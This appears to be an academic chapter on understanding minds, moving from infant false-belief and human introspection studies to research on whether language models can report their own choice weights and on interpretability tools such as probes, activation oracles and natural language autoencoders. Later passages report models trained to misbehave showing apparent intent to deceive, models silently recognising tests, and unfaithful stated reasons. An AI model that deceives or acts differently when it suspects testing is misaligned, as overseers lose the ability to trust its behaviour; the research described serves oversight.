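Several studies, however, report that infants can deal with mistakes about identity. In 2009, Scott and Baillargeon tested 18-month-olds with two toy penguins, one in a single piece and one that came apart but looked the same when assembled. The infants seemed to expect a woman to mistake one for the other. Critics replied that, because both penguins were in the scene throughout, the infants might have considered only which kinds of object were there. Buttelmann and Kovács later reported that 14-month-olds use a person's belief about an object's identity to anticipate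 what she will do. If that finding holds up, it would be a serious problem for the theory, but the general record of infant studies is a reason for caution.

Wang and Leslie (2016), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, challenge the contrast between where people look and what they say. They found that preschoolers' and adults' eye movements show the same bias that leads three-year-olds to give the wrong answer, a pull towards what they themselves believe. They think this bias comes from a reasonable starting assumption that other people believe what we do. Most of our beliefs about where things are in our own kitchens are true, so this assumption would usually be right about Sam. If they are right, looking does not avoid the difficulties that affect spoken answers.

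### What each account has to explain away

Scott and Baillargeon, in *Early False-belief Understanding*, argue that children understand false beliefs long before they can pass the story test. On such accounts, three-year-olds answer wrongly because they have to choose a response and hold back their own knowledge of where the object is, which is hard even if they know what the character believes. This explains the gap between where children look and what they say well, but not why so many looking tasks have failed to replicate, or why toddlers responded the wrong way round to a bear that didn't know where to go.

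One possible answer is that many of the tasks give toddlers little reason to care. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) notes that most involve a stranger looking for an object for her own benefit. Beliefs matter more when someone's actions affect others. Someone who throws away a bag with another person's lunch in it may be cruel, but has made an honest mistake if she thought the bag was empty. When toddlers chose between helpers, their preferences depended on what the helpers had seen. This could explain some of the failures, although it would mean that the original successes, which used the same dull scenes, were lucky.

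Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman proposed that infants use behaviour rules, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule explains the results of the location studies with infants and apes. Low and Watts argue that it can't explain why adults and some four-year-olds gave the right answer about the dog-robot, since a rule that the actor will go to the blue object predicts the wrong box. But a supporter of behaviour rules could agree that adults also have a concept of belief and use it when they answer. The remaining question would be whether the fast process uses rules or registrations, and the identity test can't settle this because "where he last saw it" and "where he registers it" pick out the same box. Kano's apes are harder to explain with behaviour rules, because an ape can use a rule about where people last saw things only once she has worked out what they could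 see.

Wayne Christensen and John Michael accept that understanding other minds involves more than one process, but reject the division into two systems with separate jobs. They propose that several systems share information and cooperate to produce a prediction. This helps explain how an infant might sometimes deal with identity, or how a person's own belief might influence her gaze. But they have to explain why cooperation failed in the 14 adults who looked at one box and named the other. They could say that the information arrived too late to guide the eyes. That is plausible, but a theory that allows any amount of sharing at any speed would be hard to test unless it specified when sharing should fail.

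If the different tests all measured a single grasp of belief, we might also expect children who do well on one to do well on the others. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) notes that some researchers have found no correlation between children's performance on looking tasks and on tasks where they help someone. This is evidence that the tasks draw on several processes, but unreliable tasks would also fail to correlate.

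### Sensitivity to beliefs without the concept

Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment shows that infants' expectations about a woman's choice depended on what she believed. Her goal stayed the same, her belief varied, and the infants expected different choices. But each infant saw her with only one belief, so the experiment doesn't show that any infant knew that *her choice* depended on it, or that she would have reached for the other box if she had believed something else. It therefore doesn't establish that the infants had belief-sensitive understanding without the concept of belief.

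The three-year-olds who looked correctly but answered incorrectly are a better candidate. Their looks matched what the woman believed about the ball, but most of them could not use this to answer a simple question about her. This is much like DF, who could turn a card to fit a slot but couldn't show the slot's angle. Since the same children looked incorrectly in the dog-robot case, they may well have been tracking registration rather than belief.

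Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022), in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, suggest that infants and toddlers first deal with mistaken people directly, by responding to what they do, and only later think about beliefs from the outside. A toddler who sees Sam reach for the red tin might shout "No!" and point to the blue one. She does more than expect him to open the red tin, because she treats him as making a mistake that she can correct. But goal-based understanding would be enough for this, since she could compare what he is doing with what would get him the biscuits, without thinking about why he is doing it.

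So none of these results shows belief-sensitive understanding without the concept of belief, and it isn't obvious what kind of result could. Suppose a toddler expects Sam to change his choice when he hears where the biscuits are, to ignore what a joker tells him, and to choose the wrong tin if he mistakes it for another. She also keeps quiet about the move when she wants the biscuits for herself. This would be good evidence that she knows his choice depends on what he believes, but equally good evidence that she has the concept of belief, at least if having the concept is a matter of what she can do with it.

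## How well people and language models know their own choices

Unlike an infant, Sam can tell us why he opened the red tin. He will probably say he thought the biscuits were in it, and he will be right. But anyone who had watched him could give the same answer, so it is weak evidence that he knows more about how he decided than an onlooker could work out. Having made the decision doesn't guarantee that he understands it either, because being in a state is different from knowing about it, as Dretske's pressure gauge illustrates. Better evidence would come from choices whose real basis an onlooker would not guess.

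### Choosing between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the 52 shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. In a similar study with four different nightgowns, 378 people also favoured the garment on the right. Nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

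In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled how often students gave the answer the researchers were aiming for, in this case "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students gave reasons such as that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the words they had memorised, though nearly all the students could still recall them.

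Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by looking inwards. They think people are sometimes right, but only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Their best evidence for this comes from 152 students who read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some read a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect as those readers reported.

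Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more.

It is also hard to tell which individuals were wrong. Suppose 20 of the 52 people chose the right-hand pair and 5 chose the left-hand pair. If position had no effect, about 13 people would have chosen each pair, so position may have changed the choice of only seven of the 20. In that case, the other 13 would have been right to deny that it affected them.

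Critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. This matters because knowing what you believed is different from knowing what caused the belief. A shopper who says "the knit is finer" may be correctly reporting what she believed when she chose, even though the belief is false and the position of the stockings may have caused it. Or she may have thought of the knit only when the interviewer asked. The study doesn't show which happened, so it is good evidence that people miss some causes of their choices, but much weaker evidence that they don't know the beliefs behind them.

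### Estimating weights from choices

To check what someone says about her choices, researchers need an independent estimate of how she made them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, developed a way to get one. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies, and each person made 100 choices between two options that varied on nine attributes. Two studies used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

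An attribute's *weight* is how much it matters to the person choosing. Suppose home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for quiet, and home B scores 0.4 for size and 0.8 for quiet. Ann multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results for each home. A's total is higher only if 0.4 times her weight for size is more than 0.6 times her weight for quiet, so if she picks A, size must matter to her more than one and a half times as much as quiet. Many different weights could lead to the same choice, and she may sometimes make mistakes, but a computer can find the weights that best fit all 100 choices.

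Some people choose by a shortcut, or *heuristic*, such as looking only at the attribute they care about most, instead of adding up weighted scores. Morris and colleagues therefore fitted several models to each person's choices, including the full calculation and combinations of three common heuristics. They checked that the procedure could recover the weights and methods of simulated choosers. The full calculation best described only 40% of the participants. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used it, so they probably misjudged how well people knew their own choices.

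After making their choices, participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute. They also read descriptions of the three heuristics and said whether they had used them. The researchers compared these answers with the estimates from the choices. For each person, they calculated the correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 means the two rose and fell exactly in step and 0 means they were unrelated.

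### What people report well

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation for weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Reported the whole strategy correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People knew their weights well, especially when choosing homes. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80. Some of the high scores were easy to get, because about half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute and only had to name it. But excluding these people lowers the averages only slightly.

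People were less accurate about their strategy. Between 35% and 47% correctly said which of the heuristics they had used, compared with about 17% by guessing. This measure is harsher than a correlation, because someone who is wrong about one heuristic gets no credit for the other two. Someone with an independent 70% chance of being right about each heuristic would get all three right only 34% of the time. Still, people seem to know what mattered to them better than they know how they combined it into a choice. The belief-sensitive onlooker, by contrast, knows the general form of Sam's choice but not its particulars.

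Individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Their scores on questionnaires about how well they understood themselves didn't predict their accuracy, so a person's feeling that she knows why she chose something is poor evidence that she does.

These results are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and gave them 100 similar choices to learn from. Nisbett and Wilson gave their participants no such warning, and accepted that people might do better if alerted in advance.

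The study also tests only part of what Sam would have to know about his own choice. A weight is like the strength of a desire, but Sam's choice also depends on a mistaken belief. The participants could read each home's attributes off the screen, so nobody had to report a false belief about how big a home was.

A participant can also get a low score without being wrong about herself. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with how they rate those answers, and considers two other explanations for a mismatch. The researchers' measure of an attribute may not match what the person has in mind, or how much the attribute matters to her may change with the situation. Ann may care about quiet when she needs somewhere to work, but hardly at all when she wants a holiday flat.

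What people say about their preferences can add to what their choices reveal. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system that infers people's preferences from their choices, describes them in ordinary language and lets people correct the description. In tests with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the corrections helped the system predict choices it had not yet seen.

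### Whether we know ourselves by interpretation

Ann could report her weights accurately by watching herself choose. If she kept picking the bigger home, she might infer that she cares about size. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each of a group of observers all the choices one earlier participant had made, and asked for that person's weights and strategy. They paid the observers, but not the original participants, for accuracy. The observers still did worse, with average correlations for weights of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the original participants. Being demographically similar to the chooser didn't help, which is evidence that choosers were not just relying on ideas about what people like them prefer.

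The result looks like a problem for Peter Carruthers, who thinks that we have no direct access to our own beliefs, desires and decisions. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), he argues that we know them through the same capacity we use to understand other people. He allows that we can introspect perceptions and mental images, but thinks that getting from these to an attitude, such as a belief, always takes interpretation, which we don't notice because it is so fast and unconscious. He calls this the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011). Rimkevičius (2020) reports in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* that Carruthers claims as an advantage of the theory that it leaves few old discoveries unexplained. The theory fits the stocking study well, because a shopper who interprets her own choice as she would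 a stranger's will overlook position, which she wouldn't expect to affect a stranger either.

The objection is that if people know their own choices only in the way they know other people's, observers who saw every choice should have been as accurate as the choosers. Carruthers can reply that the choosers had more to interpret. Ann may have heard herself think "too much traffic", or pictured herself in the tiny kitchen, and her observer could not observe either. This is a fair reply, so comparing choosers with observers is not enough to refute the theory. A better test would have people think aloud as they choose and give observers the recordings. If the observers still did worse, Carruthers would have to say what else the choosers were interpreting.

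### Giving language models known weights

Researchers have to estimate the weights behind people's choices, but with a language model they can decide in advance what the weights should be. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They made up preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo and Thor for a refrigerator. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then *fine-tuned* the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each character. The weights did not appear in these examples.

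The training worked. The weights the researchers estimated from new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, where each model couldn't see its earlier choices, they also asked it how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights behind its choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without fine-tuning, the same models' answers correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result.

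Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights more accurately. They gave the models the correct weights for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then did the same with the two halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

The improvement also transferred to 100 characters that had not appeared in any training. For these, the models had to rely on their existing assumptions about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the results with random weights, because common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports. The researchers tested only choices between options with several attributes, so they don't know whether the training would improve reports about other processes.

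### Whether the reports depend on the weights

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning might have given a model the weights it uses in its choices and, separately, a disposition to state them. Two of the researchers, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, later named this problem *causal bypassing* in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model take risks and also leaves it with stored knowledge that it is "risk-seeking". If the model stopped taking risks, it would still describe itself that way. Similarly, a person might correctly say she used a rule of thumb, but only because she has read that most people use it.

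Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the study with strong controls but note that the models may rely on stored self-knowledge. They think introspection in the strong sense requires a representation *of* another representation, which is close to the conceptual constraint. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of a network's internal activity passed a threshold. It might always be right without representing that activity as a state of its own. In one of their experiments, four language models often mistook the effects of a written prompt for direct tampering with their internal states, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

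Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the original experiment on five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and two Gemma-4 models. All the Qwen3 models learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new weights with any accuracy. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers can't explain. Of the Gemma-4 models, only the larger, with 31 billion parameters, reported accurately. The replication provides useful support from different models, but it isn't independent, because Plunkett worked on both studies.

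With better training settings, the largest Qwen3 model learned to choose well long before it learned to report well. At one early checkpoint, or saved version, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers had not trained the model on reports.

To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues switched off what the model had learned, one layer at a time. In the later version, the information about weights seemed to sit five or six layers earlier. They suggest that this put it where the model's existing machinery for producing descriptions could use it. They then trained 32 accurate reporters and 32 inaccurate ones, and measured how far the same learned parameters mattered for both choosing and reporting. Similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate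 reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This is evidence that accurate reports tend to share a cause with the choices they describe. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports bypass its weights.

Researchers have also compared language models with observers, in this case other models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour better than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. In a different test, however, a model's judgements about grammar matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on whether models have special access to their own states as mixed.

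### When choices and statements come apart

A fluent explanation of a choice can leave out what influenced it. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) reports something like the stocking effect in language models. The researchers asked twelve models, including GPT-4o-mini, three versions of Gemini and four of Claude, to recommend one of five made-up hotels and give a reason. They randomly varied the hotels' attributes and order in the list to measure what affected the recommendations. Being first in the list was worth about $12 a night on average, but the models did not name position as a reason. They mentioned brand too often, although belonging to a chain lowered a hotel's chances by only 1.8 percentage points. The reasons they gave still correlated with what influenced them, at between 0.59 and 0.85, but a traveller couldn't tell from the reasons alone which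 ones to believe.

A self-report can also be right in general but wrong about the details. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey describes adding a pattern of activity representing a concept to a model's internal state and asking whether the model could detect it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify the concept.

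The early version of the largest Qwen3 model had the opposite problem. It chose well for 100 characters but could not accurately report the weights that guided its choices. It had the words to answer, since it could give a number for each attribute, but the numbers were mostly wrong. This makes it more like DF, who could post the card but not show the slot's angle, than like the man who had the stroke.

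Unlike DF's problem, the model's was not permanent. In the one training run where Atkinson and colleagues let the model reason before answering, its reports were much better, even early in training. It might have worked out the weights by considering a few imaginary choices, much as an observer would infer them from Ann's choices of homes. In that case, the answers it gave without reasoning were a poor guide to what it could find out about itself.

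Accurate choosing alone doesn't show that the model understood how it chose, just as posting the card doesn't show that DF understood how she turned it. It would be better evidence if the model could use its weights for something other than choosing, without having to state them. For example, it might recognise which of two strangers would choose as Macbeth does, or decline to choose a condo for someone with very different tastes from his. Atkinson and colleagues didn't test this. *Introspection in LLMs* points out that experiments of this kind usually count a model as using an introspective state only if the model can describe that state.

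## Whether knowing the mechanism can replace knowing beliefs and goals

People and language models can both be wrong about how they choose, which is one reason to study the mechanism instead of relying on what they tell us. Suppose the person with the brain scanner could trace every signal from Sam's eyes to his hand and work out how he would move in any situation. Some philosophers argue that she would still be missing something, even though she would always know which tin he was about to open and would never have to ask what he thought.

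### Dennett's Martians

In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords as he speaks. But he could have placed the same order with many other movements and sounds, and the market would have reacted in the same way. These alternatives may have little in common physically. Dennett thinks that Martians who didn't see them all as orders for the same shares would be missing a real pattern.

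He also imagines a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict what will happen after a telephone call. A man tells his wife he is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and she asks him to buy some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating the motions of an enormous number of particles, so the Earthling's success without such calculations looks like magic to the Martian.

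Zenon Pylyshyn makes a similar point in his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*. A man sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. We expect him to dial another 1, because he knows the emergency number and thinks someone needs help. He could have heard the crash or been told about it instead, and he could have dialled with either hand. If we describe only his nerves and muscles, each combination is a different sequence of events. We can cover them all with one generalization if we mention what he knows and what he wants.

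The same is true of Sam. He could learn that the biscuits are in the red tin by seeing them put there or by reading a note, and he could open the tin himself or ask Ann to pass it. The person with the scanner could predict each case correctly without noticing what the cases have in common.

If she can calculate what Sam would do in any circumstances, she can answer every what-if question about him without noticing this. She could even search for a pattern of sound that would make him open the blue tin. She might find that the sounds of "they're in the blue tin" work, and that a note with those words works too. But she couldn't explain why the sounds and the ink have the same effect unless she noticed that they give him the same information, and by then she would be well on the way to having the concept of belief.

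So someone could predict and control Sam perfectly, as the Martians do, without this kind of explanation. Whether the Martians understand him depends on how much explanation counts toward understanding, which was also the difficulty with Rosa. The argument is stronger for human observers, because we can't do the Martians' calculations and need the generalizations even to predict Sam.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

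In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine for which they had a complete record, something nobody has for a human brain. The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and the connections between them. A simulation built from this map was accurate enough to run old video games, and it let Jonas and Kording record every wire and disable any transistor.

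Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three kinds of behaviour. First they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A researcher who found a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed might call it the *Donkey Kong* transistor. Jonas and Kording think this would be very misleading, because these transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that aren't specific to any game.

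Other methods also found patterns that revealed little about how the chip works. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, though Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors did not directly set it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one physical type. A statistical test of which regions influence each other identified some connections correctly and missed others.

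None of the methods led to the much more useful description that electrical engineering students learn. In that description, the chip reads an instruction from memory, carries it out and reads the next one. An example of an instruction is to add the numbers in two small stores called registers.

Jonas and Kording answer the objection that a brain is not a microprocessor by pointing out that several of the differences should have made the chip *easier* to understand. The chip has only a few thousand parts and no randomness, and they had full access to it. They also accept that neurons have far more inputs than transistors, that much more happens in parallel in a brain, and that evolution works differently from a team of engineers.

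Jonas and Kording also mention a problem with their choice of tasks, because they only watched the games start up, which involves many operations at once. They might have learned more by disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single sum. This is a better objection, because neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one operation, although Jonas and Kording doubt that this is often possible with a brain.

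The study also has limited bearing on beliefs and goals. Its methods missed registers, instructions and addition. To recognise addition, a researcher has to know what the physical states represent, as with Egan's adding machine. But engineers understand the chip very well without thinking that it believes anything or wants to win at *Space Invaders*. So the study supports the claim that understanding requires more than a description of the parts, but not the claim that it requires a list of beliefs and goals.

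It also doesn't show that a complete map of the mechanism was useless. Someone who knew how engineers build adders could have searched the map for one. She would have found it because she already had the idea of adding, not because a statistical method had produced that idea from the recordings.

### Chalmers on beliefs and goals in AI

Chalmers argues that to understand an AI system, we often need to know its beliefs and goals, or states very like them. Researchers might look inside a system for its algorithms, which are the procedures it follows, or for the concepts it uses. He thinks they should also look for propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, because concepts leave too much open.

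Suppose a researcher finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system. The system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even if the researcher knows the whole proposition, the system could have different attitudes to it. For example, a system that helps a bank decide on loans might represent that applicants from a certain group are often refused. It matters greatly whether this is a belief about the world or a goal.

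Sam's case has the same two gaps. If the scanner showed that his concepts of biscuits and the red tin were active, we wouldn't know whether he was thinking that the biscuits are in the tin or that they aren't. And if we knew he was thinking of the proposition that the biscuits are in the tin, we still wouldn't know whether he believed it, hoped it was true or was supposing it for the sake of argument.

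One might reply that the algorithm is enough, since it determines everything the system does. Chalmers accepts that it could be enough in principle, but gives three weaknesses of explanations that use only algorithms:

- They may be very hard for people to follow.
- They may predict what a system does without telling us why it did it.
- They may miss generalizations.

The first weakness comes from our limited intelligence, so it wouldn't affect the Martians. On the second, an algorithmic explanation does identify the cause of an action, so Chalmers presumably means that it doesn't give the system's *reasons*. Someone who doubts that AI systems have reasons won't see this as a loss. The third, which is Dennett's and Pylyshyn's point, is the strongest because it doesn't depend on our limited intelligence or on a particular view of reasons.

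Chalmers calls himself an explanatory pluralist, meaning that he thinks one thing can have several good explanations. He doesn't claim that beliefs and goals always give the best one, and he says that an algorithmic explanation will often be better for prediction. This makes his position easier to defend, but it also means that someone who cares only about prediction may not need to know a system's beliefs.

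His practical proposal is a *thought log*, a record of a system's propositional attitudes over time. Another system would produce the log from the first one's algorithm and internal states. In his example, the log records that a chess program has the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to a certain square will win. The program then forms the goal of making that move, and makes it. A log for Sam would record that he has the goal of eating a biscuit and a credence of 0.9 that the biscuits are in the red tin, and that he then forms the goal of opening that tin and opens it.

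A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably believes infinitely many others. If Sam believes that the biscuits are in the red tin, he arguably also believes that they are in the red tin or on the moon. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or only the most important ones. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes led to which others, and which internal mechanisms were responsible. The links between attitudes seem essential for understanding, because a reader without them might be like the daughter who knew that old batteries caused the fire but couldn't see how.

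### What researchers could find by 2024

Chalmers reviews the methods available when he wrote. Several use *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. One method trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether something is the case.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes on its activations. One probe detected whether a particular square held a black piece. That could have been just a correlation, so they changed the activations to the pattern for a white piece. The network then made moves that suited a white piece. This is good evidence that the network represented a proposition about the board and used it much as a player uses a belief.

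The method requires a separate probe for each proposition, and researchers have to know whether the proposition is true to train the probe. A probe trained this way may detect what is true rather than what the system takes to be true. Changing the activations reduces this risk because it shows what the network does when its representation no longer matches the board. But the method doesn't obviously extend to goals.

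Jiahai Feng and colleagues studied how language models combine concepts. Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Ann lives in France. A list of its active concepts would include both people and both countries, but it wouldn't show who lives where. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to detect which of them the model had bound together. With these probes, they could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. This closes the first of Chalmers's gaps, but only for the kinds of proposition the researchers had chosen in advance.

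A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, does not require this choice. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, used one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. They could interpret just under half of the features, though they relied on Claude's help. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

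This method can find concepts that nobody was looking for, but it mostly doesn't identify beliefs or goals. Chalmers points out that some features may not represent concepts at all. For example, one feature was active when the model flattered people, but a model could flatter people without representing the concept of flattery.

### Words a model is ready to say

Newer methods produce much more readable results. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a "Jacobian lens" that lists the words a model is disposed to say, now or later, at each stage of its processing. A model processes its input in a series of layers. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, written as a list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand texts to estimate a matrix *J*, which gives the average effect that a small change at this layer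 has on the final layer. The model already has a matrix *W* that turns final activations into a score for each word. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens gives each word the score

> *W J h*

and researchers read the words with the highest scores.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the part of the activations corresponding to "spider" for the part corresponding to "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that each had an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

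These results are much better evidence than a correlation, because changing the representation changes the answer in a sensible way. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens shows only which concepts are present. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how those concepts are related, and a list containing "kill" and "humans" would leave open the question Chalmers raised. The lens also misses concepts with no single-word name, or shows them in pieces, as when "prompt" and "injection" appear separately.

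We also can't tell from a word on the list whether the model has a belief or an intention. In some safety tests, "fake" appeared when a model seemed to recognise that the scenario was artificial, and the natural reading is that the model believed something was fake. The word also appeared in models whose training had made them misbehave on coding tasks, as they began to answer an ordinary request for code. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign of an intention to deceive. Their interpretation is plausible, but it relies on knowing how they had trained the models as well as on the word.

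One experiment came closer to identifying a plan. A model had made choice A, and the prompt said that the outcome had made it happy or sad. The model then had to decide whether to repeat the choice. Words such as "repeat" scored highly after a happy outcome and words such as "switch" after a sad one, though every prompt mentioned both strategies. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the two representations, the model's choices reversed. The evidence for an attitude here is that the representation guides the choice, as an intention would and a mere thought about switching would not.

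### Putting activations into sentences

Two other methods give answers in whole sentences. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model that researchers train to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles for four models on about a million examples each. A user can ask an oracle what the model was thinking about or what it was trying to do.

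*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists three common problems with these oracles: they often make things up, their answers are often too vague to be wrong, and it is hard to tell where a correct answer came from. An oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the model's input text and then answer from that text, as anyone who read it could.

Bauer and colleagues tried to make this shortcut less useful. They split passages of a model's written reasoning in two and had another model write questions about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but answerable from its activations. Training on these questions, along with several other changes, raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The new oracles still frequently made things up.

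Asking an oracle several times helps. In one test, an oracle identified a secret word correctly 47% of the time. When an answer was accepted only if at least eight out of ten attempts agreed, 94% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19% of cases had one.

The other method is meant to work without known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes activations in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Anthropic explains that researchers can't check the descriptions directly because nobody knows what thoughts the activations encode, so they use the quality of the reconstruction instead. After training, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

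A false description can still allow good reconstruction. If two people agreed to call every red tin "blue", one could work out from the other's false report that a tin was red. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such a code less likely by starting the training with ordinary summaries and penalising large departures from the model's original way of writing. But the descriptions still contained false details. For example, when a text was about a dynasty, the description might name a king the text never mentioned.

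They also tested whether the descriptions identified something that affected the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description mentioned rabbits, carrots and habits. The researchers changed these to mice, cheese and houses, turned both versions back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's state. This steered the model to the new rhyme about half the time.

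The descriptions can include whole propositions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it believed the user's first language was Russian. They helped the researchers find the source of the problem, which was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. But these examples might have produced the same behaviour without the model having anything as definite as a belief about the user, so finding them doesn't prove that it had that belief.

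### Checking an unspoken belief

Beliefs that a model never mentions are the hardest to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions in which Claude seemed to suspect that researchers were testing it, though it had not said so. They had no independent record of Claude's beliefs to compare these with, so they checked that such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and that they became less common when the researchers made a test more realistic.

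The first check is like watching Sam when nobody has moved the biscuits. A method that detected only whether something *was* a test would pass it. The second check is better because the model is less likely to recognise the more realistic version as a test, even though it still is one. But a method that detected only whether a text looked artificial would pass both checks. A stronger experiment would use two texts that looked equally artificial and give the model good reason to think that only one was a test.

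*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle directly whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, which means real use. The researchers ask with the options in both orders, because an oracle may favour the one it reads last. In one version, they force the oracle to choose one of the two words. This makes the results easy to compare, but it produces an answer even if the model has no belief about the matter.

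The table shows how far each method gets.

| Method | What it produces | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
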